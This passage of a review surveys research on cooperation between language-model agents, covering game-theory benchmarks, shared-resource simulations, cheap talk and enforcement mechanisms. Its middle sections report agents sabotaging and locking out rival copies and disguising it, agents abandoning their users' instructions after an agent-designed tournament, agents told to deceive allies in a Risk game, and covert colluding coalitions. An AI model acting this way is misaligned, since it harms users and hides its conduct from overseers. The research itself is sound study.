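| Stag hunt | 57% | 20%, 85% | 76% | −11 points |
| Battle of the sexes | 47% | 23%, 68% | 49% | −23 points |
| Chicken | 77% | 36%, 92% | 13% | +2 points |
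| Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | 2%, 98% | 32% | −47 points |

Across all scenarios, the models reached the best outcome 61% of the time. They missed it in 20% of Coordination games and 53% of Prisoner's Dilemmas, but conflicting interests do not explain all the failures. In the battle of the sexes, both sides want to match, yet the models did slightly worse than if each had tossed a coin. In the stag hunt, the best outcome is stable, but both sides chose the safe action in about 19% of cases and failed to match in another 24%. In Chicken, the models usually avoided a crash by both giving way, although either side could then have gained by going straight. Cobben and colleagues suggest that the severity of the crash deters aggression.

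The last column separates the two kinds of problem better. It gives results for 14 of the models when they saw only a payoff table with the actions labelled A and B. Coordination improved, probably because two copies of a model tend to pick the same label. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, average mutual cooperation across these models fell from 50% to 3%, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 98% to zero. The models had been cooperating because of something in the stories, such as the danger of an arms race, rather than because of the payoffs.

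Misunderstanding the game does not explain defection either. Grok 4.1 Fast identified the type of game correctly in about 90% of cases but reached mutual cooperation in only 2% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. In their written reasoning, four models focused on maximising their own payoff 27 percentage points more often when the players did not reach the best joint outcome. These tendencies were fairly repeatable. When the researchers ran 13 of the models five times on a subset of the scenarios, each model's overall score typically varied by less than 2 points. Newer models have since overtaken all 15 models in the study.

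A cooperative model does much worse with a less cooperative partner. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best outcome in 88% of scenarios when paired with a copy of itself, but in 67% when paired with other models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its score was 44 points lower with other models. The researchers calculated these figures by recombining existing answers, which they could do because no model knew who was advising the other side.

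### New rules described in the prompt

Cobben and colleagues also tested five changes to the rules: a message from the other side, a binding contract, penalties for breaking an agreement, a side payment, and advice from a mediator. They described each one in a few added sentences and left the stated payoffs as they were. The six models' average score was 62% at baseline. All five changes raised it, by amounts ranging from 3 points for contracts to 31 points for the mediator.

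The mediator's advantage is hard to interpret because the added text says a respected expert recommends a particular action, which is also the one the benchmark rewards. The result may show only that models follow advice. A contract that binds the other side leaves the model free to exploit that side. In Chicken, when the prompt said the other side had contracted to give way, models often went straight, and crashes rose from 6% to 38%. Messages raised crashes to 26%. CoopEval, which a later section covers, tests similar remedies in games with abstract payoffs.

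Small changes in presentation also worsened results. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the rate of best outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 points on average, though some models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, barely changed. Shuffling the order of the options in Coordination games lowered success by 10.5 points, which suggests that models had been matching partly by choosing the first option.

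### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Early studies found that reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, were more selfish than models that answer directly. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models in one-shot games, with 100 trials each. In its public goods game, each of four players decides whether to contribute to a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A player who contributes gets back only half of its own contribution, but the group gets back twice that contribution.

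| Model without reasoning, model with reasoning | Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so the first row does not isolate its effect. The Claude comparison comes closest, because it switches a feature of one model on and off, and it shows only a small drop. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in steps. With 15 steps, cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The procedure may therefore have added a selfish goal as well as more reasoning.

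The selfish models did well individually but badly as a group. Over ten rounds, o1 earned more than GPT-4o when they were in the same group. But groups of only o1 averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion with a longer game. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds and could join an institution whose members spent tokens to reward or punish each other. Four traditional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2.

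In the same study, however, o3-mini contributed more when the researchers raised its reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort agents still earned only 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished. Punishment is a likely reason, since each token spent on it takes another three from the target.

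Later studies give little support to the idea that reasoning generally reduces cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, mostly in ten-round games, and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company developed a model was a better predictor of cooperation than the model's reasoning capability. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rates with and without thinking were within a percentage point of each other. Cooperation fell across successive small OpenAI models and rose across Google's.

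The figures for the largest models in that study are less certain because those models played each scripted opponent only once per game. Only the smaller models also played each other, so a difference between Claude Opus and Claude Haiku could come partly from their opponents.

Newer models may be more selective about when they cooperate. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), de Melo, Feng and colleagues had models play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners. On average, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated 43% to 57% of the time, and their successors Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 52% to 57% of the time. The newer models cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous partner and 18% with an exploitative one. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and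 GPT-5.2 always defected. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the two generations differ in training and size as well as in reasoning.

The setting can also matter more than the type of model. In the public goods game of *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-preview never cooperated without communication, but both cooperated fully once agents could exchange non-binding messages. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models cooperated more when some group members were steadfast cooperators and when the prompt emphasised a long future together. Li and Shirado's results hold for several models from 2024 and early 2025 in particular games, but they do not show that better reasoning leads to defection.

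### When is defection a mistake?

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the right choice for an agent whose only objective is its own payoff. Whether defection is a failure depends on the objective the agent was supposed to have. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left any goal out of their prompts, so their experiment measures what models do by default, and an agent that kept its tokens did not disobey its instructions.

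The stories in GT-HarmBench are more ambiguous, because one party asks for advice and says which result would be best for it. The defence minister says that accelerating while the rival holds back would be the best outcome. An adviser that served only the minister's stated interests would recommend accelerating regardless of what the rival did. Cobben and colleagues count the resulting arms race as a failure because they score the two sides' combined payoff.

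In many of the stories, the players' choices also affect other people. In one, two psychiatrists decide whether to rush patients through the consent process for a drug trial. Cutting corners would help a psychiatrist's career, but a good adviser would have reason to object even if the other psychiatrist also cut corners. Conversely, a model that always chose the best outcome for the players would sometimes be colluding against outsiders.

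An agent's beliefs about its partner may also affect whether it cooperates. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section expects its partner to make the same choice as itself with probability q. It then expects 2q points from cooperating and q + 3(1 − q) from defecting, so cooperating has the higher expected score when q is above 3/4. This reasoning is invalid in standard game theory, because the agent's choice does not cause its partner's. But two copies of a model given the same prompt often do choose alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models a score for how similar their partner was to them. The effect on cooperation varied drastically between models, and their choices followed the paper's formal model of similarity more closely when they used more reasoning effort. An agent that reasons more may therefore have more grounds to cooperate with a copy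 of itself.

In the harmony game, by contrast, an agent does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does, so neither selfishness nor concern for others justifies defecting. De Melo and colleagues found that the older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. GPT-4o, one of the older models, defected because its partner had a competitive reputation. Some of the older models' apparent selfishness was therefore confusion, and some of their cooperation may have been too.

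### Sharing a renewable resource

When a game is repeated, short-sighted selfishness hurts even the selfish agent. GovSim, a simulation from 2024, put groups of language-model agents in charge of a fishery, a pasture or a river that they could use up. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules for a version without communication. A lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and in each of 12 rounds the agents privately choose how much to catch. After each round, the remaining fish double, up to 100 units, but the lake collapses if fewer than 5 units remain.

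Five agents can catch 10 units each in every round, because the 50 units left in the lake double back to 100. If one agent takes 11, the lake recovers only to 98, and the group must catch 2 fewer units in the next round to restore it. If the agents share that cut equally, the agent that took 11 gains 1 unit and loses 0.4. But if they all go back to catching 10 units each, the shortfall doubles every round, and they empty the lake in round 7.

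According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the original GovSim study sustained the shared resource, mostly because the others could not reason about the long-term effects of their catch. That failure differs from calculating correctly and then choosing to defect. More capable models should make fewer such errors, but they could also get better at taking a little extra while others hold back. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of a similar problem, concludes from the earlier literature that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

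Later versions of the simulation changed who makes the rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could write and vote on their own laws, including penalties for excessive catches. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the rate of whole-group survival by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to keep everyone alive (see the next section). Agents in the original simulation all had equal rights, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gave one agent the right to seize everything left in the pool.

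### Cooperating with unfamiliar partners

The games discussed so far offer a few fixed choices. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which agents had to find opportunities to cooperate through open-ended conversation. Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model, so the teams competed on the surrounding code, such as memory and planning instructions.

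The contest had five kinds of scenario. In one, workers decide whether to strike for higher pay. A strike succeeds only if enough of them join, but each worker can earn wages by working while the others strike. In the others, agents haggle over prices, choose a pub with friends, negotiate an alliance between villages, or play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma on a reality show.

The organisers tested each entry in two ways. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the entry formed the majority and had to keep cooperating with each other when they met a few unfamiliar agents. In "visitor" scenarios, the entry joined a majority of unfamiliar agents and had to adapt to their habits. The final tests used 14 scenarios and background agents that the teams had not seen. Some of these agents were uncooperative, so an entry could not succeed by cooperating with everyone. The leading entries also played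 each other.

The average entry scored 0.43 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score, to 1, the highest. Only five entries were clearly better than the organisers' baseline, the "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed most from the baseline in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Agents also lost track of their task or acted selfishly in ways their designers had not intended.

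Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests the teams had fitted their designs to familiar partners and settings. This resembles the gap between self-play and cross-play, but here the agents' interests also partly conflicted. Smith and colleagues note that Gemma sometimes produced irrelevant output, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

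### Do simulated groups behave like people?

If language models cooperated as people do, researchers could use them to predict how human groups would behave. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with nine open-weight models to test whether they do. Each agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours in a network and chose either to cooperate with all of them or to defect against all of them. A cooperator earned 7 from each cooperating neighbour and a defector earned 10, while neither earned anything from a neighbour that defected.

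The nine models cooperated at very different levels. The researchers continued with a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation level was closest to the human average, so its match with the human results is partly due to that selection. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and it was similar in a regular grid and in a network where some agents had many more neighbours than others.

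The individual agents were less like people. In the grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The simulated agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. They also responded differently from people to their neighbours' most recent choices. Making 20% of the agents choose at random brought some measures closer to the human data, but did not correct how the other agents made decisions.

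A language model that matches people's average cooperation rate in one setting may not match it in another. In the human data used by *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the language models did not show this drop of nearly half, so a researcher who used them to predict the effect of separating regular partners would have missed it.

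## What do agents do when their goals cannot all be met?

In some situations, such as the fishery with too few fish to keep everyone alive, at least one agent must miss its goal whatever the group does. Agents with incompatible goals can still avoid a wasteful fight, and in one recent model they nearly always ended up doing so. But agents that reach a settlement may abandon what their users asked for. Agents can also learn less from each other's messages as their goals diverge.

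### The loss that no compromise removes

Suppose three agents control one thermostat for users who want 18, 21 and 24 degrees. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance between the setting and its user's target. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, analyses problems of this kind, in which several agents want to set one shared state to different values. When all the losses count equally, the average loss at a setting x is:

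average loss = (x − m)² + V

Here m is the mean of the targets and V is their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The mean is 21 and the variance is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6, so the average loss at 21 degrees is 6. At 20 degrees the three losses are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7.

Better learning or communication could bring the agents to 21 degrees, but it could not reduce the average loss below 6. A single controller that knew all three targets would face the same limit. In the climbing game, by contrast, better coordination could have removed the whole loss.

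The average also does not show who bears the loss. At 21 degrees, one user gets exactly the right temperature and the other two lose 9 each. The Pareto test cannot identify a best setting between 18 and 24 degrees, because any change within that range that helps one user hurts another. Total welfare is highest at 21 degrees only if the losses count equally. If the third user's loss counts four times as much, the best setting rises to 22.5. Farzulla warns that such weights may be engineering choices that do not measure what is at stake for each person.

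Separate thermostats would remove the loss, unless the users also shared a limit such as an energy budget. Farzulla summarises an experiment with learning agents in which more similar targets reduced losses when the agents all acted on one shared state. When each agent learned independently with its own private state, similarity could make no difference on average, because the other agents' targets did not affect its problem. Farzulla had also proposed a single formula for friction that combined stakes, missing information and alignment, but it predicted the losses less well than a model that gave each factor a separate effect.

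### Three agents and one backend

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of agents with incompatible instructions, inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of one Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of a web service that runs on a server. Each copy was told to use a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Programming languages have no midpoint to compromise on, as temperatures do. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model.

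Each instruction was harmless on its own. Yet every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage their work while protecting its own. Some agents disguised what they were doing. The researchers sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to take part any further.
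- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- **No settlement:** the agents reached none of these.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs (about 118 of 120). Anthropic has since released newer models.

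The 98% figure describes only how runs ended, and Mythos 5 sometimes used force before then. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that these models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively. Their greater skill also made them faster at using force, and a lockout could do real damage before anyone reversed it.

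Agents stopped fighting when they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of the successful runs, they apologised in notes or in the messages attached to code changes, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. Anthropic attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a recurring inability to consider other agents' goals. That explanation fits the transcripts, but the experiment did not isolate this inability from other differences between the models.

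All three agents in a run were also copies of one model, so an agent that proposed a truce had partners likely to reason as it did. Claude Opus 4.5's scores fell when Cobben and colleagues paired it with other models, and the truce rate might fall too if the three agents came from different developers.

### Does a truce serve the users?

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to write the backend in whichever language performed best in a tournament. One agent, whose user wanted Rust, looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but would probably favour Rust. Rust won, and the agents working on Go and TypeScript abandoned their users' instructions.

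This was probably better than continuing to fight. If the fight leaves the backend unusable, finishing any one migration helps one user and leaves the others no worse off, so the tournament avoided a Pareto-dominated outcome. The contest measured the application's performance, which did not establish that Rust was the right choice. A user might want TypeScript because it is the only language their team can maintain. If all three agents stop and no human intervenes, the backend stays in Python and no user gets what they asked for.

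Farzulla distinguishes who controls a decision from whether the people affected authorised it. One proposed test weights each person's consent by their stake and requires the consenting share to reach a threshold, 100% in the strictest version. Suppose the three users have equal stakes and only the Rust user would accept the tournament's result. The consenting share is then one third, too little even for a simple majority. Agreement among the agents does not change this unless the users authorised them to bargain.

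An agent that stops, explains the conflict and asks a human lets the users decide. Anthropic counts both this and the tournament as truces, so although the truce rate is a good measure of whether agents stop fighting, it doesn't reliably show whether they serve the people who instructed them.

### Why talk helps less as goals diverge

The agents reached their truces by exchanging messages, so it matters when one agent can believe another. Suppose the thermostat's controller sets the temperature to the average of the agents' reported targets. If the other two are honest, the agent that wants 24 degrees can get exactly that by reporting 33. A controller that expects such exaggeration will discount the report, and some information is lost.

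*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information a sender conveys when its goals differ from the receiver's. In the standard version of the model, the sender knows a number t, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It sends a message to the receiver, who then chooses an action a. The receiver loses (a − t)² and the sender loses (a − t − b)², so the receiver's ideal action is t and the sender's is t + b. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending one does not itself change either side's loss, binds no one and cannot be verified.

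If the receiver took every message at face value, the sender would report t + b. Precise honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, but vague honesty can be. The sender reveals only which of several intervals contains t, and the receiver chooses the midpoint of that interval. When t lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the sender must be equally content with either midpoint. That condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has length L, then N intervals fill the range from 0 to 1 when:

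NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since L must be positive, the number of distinguishable messages has to satisfy:

2N(N − 1)b < 1

| Bias b | Largest N | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.05, N = 3 gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below 1, while N = 4 gives 1.2, so there can be at most three intervals. Their lengths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. Low reports are more precise because the sender has no reason to understate the number. With a bias of 0.25, N = 2 gives exactly 1, which is not below 1, so the only possible message tells the receiver nothing.

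This hurts the sender too. Its average loss equals the receiver's plus b², for a total of about 0.018 when the bias b is 0.05. If it could commit to reporting t exactly, it would lose only 0.0025. Binding agreements, which the next section covers, are valuable partly for this reason.

The formula gives the most that talk can achieve, but agents may achieve less. There is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to send an informative one. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both agents expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals. Two agents with similar goals could still settle on a worse one. When interests are fully opposed, every equilibrium gives the agents the same expected payoff as saying nothing, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

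A conversation can convey more information than a single message can. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) proves that extended talk makes better outcomes possible for biases between 0.125 and about 0.354, including 0.25. An unreliable channel can also help. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that a small chance of replacing the message with a random one can raise welfare at almost every level of bias. The paper traces the idea to an example of a sender whose carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver cannot tell whether it got lost or the sender never released it, and this uncertainty makes communication possible where a reliable messenger would be useless.

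Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that people passed on less information as their preferences diverged, as the theory predicts, but still revealed more than it predicts. For AI agents, much of the early evidence covers the easy case in which the agents' preferences don't differ. In the representative studies of learned communication that Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) describe in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, the agents share one reward.

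The model also assumes that the receiver knows the sender's bias, which a language-model agent may have to discover. Anthropic tested this by giving an agent ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, that depended on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a rate that was fixed within each test. The agent received no warning that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' routing decisions fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Better detection protects the receiver but does not give a biased sender a reason to be honest.

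### Alliances that nothing enforces

Even when only one agent can win, talk can be useful if there are more than two agents, because two of them can help each other against a third. If agents 1 and 3 both want the opposite of what agent 2 wants, they want the same thing. *The Axiom of Consent* includes a general version of this point. When the targets of every pair in a group of n agents are equally correlated, that correlation cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), or −1/3 for four agents.

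*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies alliances between rivals in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories. Each has a secret objective to control two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. A player can open one private negotiation per turn, share information, send troops to support an opponent, or make a non-binding promise not to attack.

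In one game, Yellow hid a conflicting objective from Blue and allied with both Blue and Green. It then persuaded Blue to attack Green. After Blue betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted Blue's troops and then attacked Blue to win.

The players were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning, all of which have newer successors. The researchers changed one agent's rules or instructions and compared its win rate with that of an unmodified agent from the same 162 starting positions:

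| Change to one agent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% |
| Told to deal with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| Told to bargain harder | 30.9% |
| Told to seek more support | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

Being left out of negotiations nearly halved an agent's chance of winning. Agents limited to one negotiating partner also won less often, but that drop could be due to chance. These figures measure how much negotiation helps one player, not the group, because at most one player wins each game and a deal can only shift the chance of winning from some players to others.

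The gain from deception is subject to the same arithmetic, since if all four agents followed the deceptive strategy, they could not win more than 25% of games each on average. The strategy worked against opponents that closed deals in about 94% of their negotiations and usually accepted the first offer. When instructed to deceive, the agent sent a misleading message in 83% of negotiations, up from 21%, but it still kept 62% of its agreements, down from 71%. Much of the deception therefore involved something other than breaking promises, such as hiding an objective.

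Unmodified agents kept about 70% of their agreements although nothing forced them to. This may be partly because a player who keeps a promise can make another deal later. Agents told to stay with a single partner kept 77%, which is consistent with this explanation.

O'Neill and colleagues also had 40 people play 82 games, each against three AI agents. The people won 41.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the average AI agent and 44.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro from the same positions. The people promised troops in far fewer deals than the AI agents. They kept 65% of their agreements, clearly less than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 78%, but the difference from the average AI agent could be due to chance. Gemini's results show that an agent can keep most of its agreements and still win often, although Gemini also misled its partner in 31% of negotiations.

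### A minority with its own objective

In the board game, every player knows that the others are rivals. A team that expects cooperation is more exposed if some of its members pursue a different goal. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, describe each member of such a minority, or coalition, as maximising:

(1 − w) × team reward + w × coalition objective

At w = 0 the agent acts only for the team, and at w = 1 it ignores the team. The researchers give the agents instructions that correspond to different values of w, rather than setting w inside the model, and then measure what the agents do.

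The main measure is regret, the reward lost relative to a better choice. The team's overall regret is the gap between its total reward and the best possible total, rescaled so that 0 is the best result. A coalition member's individual regret is the most it could have gained by changing only its own action. If every agent's individual regret is zero, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

In one task, agents representing hospital departments schedule patients, and another agent, the provisioner, distributes supplies. The researchers instructed coalitions in three ways, using OpenAI's GPT models and Kimi-K2-Instruct, and ran each set-up with five random seeds. Ranges in the table cover the different models:

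| Coalition's instructions | Overall regret, provisioner in coalition | Overall regret, departments only |
|---|---|---|
| Raise its own reward without lowering the total | 0.04–0.09 | Near that of an honest team |
| Raise its own reward | 0.04–0.09 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Lower the team's total, whatever the cost to itself | 0.16–0.30 | 0.07–0.20 |

An honest team's regret was also about 0.04 to 0.09. When a coalition included the provisioner and sought its own reward, its members' regret was 0.02 to 0.08, usually lower than the rest of the team's. Someone watching only the team's total would not have noticed. Coalitions of departments had less control over the outcome. When they tried to gain without lowering the total, their own regret was 0.20 to 0.32. The harm a minority can do therefore depends on which agents belong to it and what they want.

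Members of a coalition can also miscoordinate. In a task where each agent claims one software ticket, colluding agents tried to steer the others by asserting authority or offering favours. In the worst cases, these tactics raised the coalition's regret to more than 2.6 times its usual level because the colluders converged on the same attractive ticket. Presenting poor choices as helpful advice worked more consistently.

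Nakamura and colleagues then asked whether agents would form a coalition without being told to. They gave two agents in an otherwise cooperative team a private channel and left every prompt unchanged. Across 19 models, a judge model rated the conversations an average of 0.51 points more collusive on a scale from 0 to 5. The pair's advantage over its teammates did not detectably increase. It grew for 11 of the 19 models, but it would grow for about half by chance if the channel had no effect.

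A follow-up with 50 seeds did find an advantage for GPT-4.1 Mini, but the researchers chose that model because its first result was high, so they treat the finding as exploratory. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of extra communication from the effect of secrecy. The evidence is therefore much stronger for coalitions that are given their own objective than for coalitions that form by themselves. In further tests, auditing the private channel and verifying agents' claims each significantly reduced collusion.

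## What keeps cooperation stable among agents with different objectives?

Nothing enforced the alliances in the board game, so a player could betray its partner whenever that was to its advantage. A designer can make betrayal less attractive by changing its consequences, without changing the agents' objectives. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to do this: repeating the game, showing an agent's record to its later partners, letting agents delegate to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts. Each can make mutual cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, where two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0.

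### Repetition and reputation

Suppose two agents play another round with probability δ each time they finish one. Both cooperate until one of them defects, and from then on both defect forever. An agent can expect these totals:

Always cooperate: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

Defect now: 3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ gives 2 for cooperating and 3 − 2δ for defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.8, an agent expects 10 points from cooperating and 7 from defecting. The threat of retaliation is credible because an agent that expects its partner to defect does best by defecting too.

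Cooperation is stable only if the agents don't know which round is the last. In a known last round, an agent has nothing to lose by defecting. If both will defect in that round, they also have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

When agents change partners every round, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again, so other agents have to retaliate on its behalf. If they all do, a defector again gets 1 point per round instead of 2, and the threshold for δ is still 1/2. But the agents now need to know more about past rounds. Suppose agent 1 defects against agent 2, and agent 3 later defects against agent 1 in retaliation. If agent 4 sees only that agent 3 defected, it cannot tell whether the defection was retaliation or unprovoked. It also needs to know whom agent 3 was playing and what that partner had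 done before.

Tewolde and colleagues use a rule under which an agent loses its good standing only by defecting against a partner in good standing. To apply this rule exactly, agents need the full history of an agent's partners, their partners, and so on. If agents see only each other's direct records, cooperation can still be a Nash equilibrium, but it may depend on threats that an agent would not want to carry out.

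### Mediation and contracts

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone sees in advance. Suppose the plan is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. Agent 1 then gets:

| Agent 1's choice | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
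| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than the alternatives, and it earns more than defecting when the partner also delegates. Delegating is safe only because the mediator's cooperation is conditional. If the mediator cooperated for every agent that delegated, an agent that delegated alone would get 0 against a defector.

Under a contract, the agents agree in advance on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose a lone defector must pay t points to the agent that cooperated:

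| Agent 1's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | t |
| Defect | 3 − t | 1 |

If t is above 1, cooperating is better in both columns. With t = 1.5, agent 1 gets 2 instead of 1.5 if its partner cooperates, and 1.5 instead of 1 if its partner defects. Reward exchange reaches the same threshold, since a lone defector that keeps 2/3 of its 3 points gives up exactly 1 point. Once both agents have signed, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, and if both cooperate, neither transfers anything.

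A non-binding promise doesn't change the payoffs in these tables, so Tewolde and colleagues do not count cheap talk as a solution to social dilemmas.

### What CoopEval tested

The paper proves that if every player in a game strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium, mediation and contracts can support that outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation with full histories can too, if another round is likely enough. "Subgame perfect" means that the strategies are still an equilibrium from every later point in the game, even after a defection, so they contain no empty threats.

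The theorem shows that a good outcome can be stable, but not that agents will reach it. Everyone defecting and rejecting every contract is also an equilibrium. The researchers therefore tested language models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas:

- **Public goods game:** each of three players either keeps 1 point or puts it into a fund that grows by half and is then split equally. Everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
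- **Traveler's Dilemma:** two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both choose 5, either could earn 6 by switching to 4, and repeated undercutting leads both to 2.
- **Trust game:** an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a business owner decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only the investor cooperates, it gets 0 and the owner gets 20.

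The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, all of which now have successors. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. For mediation and contracts, the agents wrote proposals, voted on them, and decided whether to use the winning proposal. For repetition and reputation, δ was 0.8 and the agents saw the last three rounds.

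The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the agents achieved. A score of 0% means they did as well as if everyone had defected, and 100% as well as if everyone had cooperated. The figures for single games are rescaled from the average points in the paper.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
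| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, direct record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, partners' records too | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

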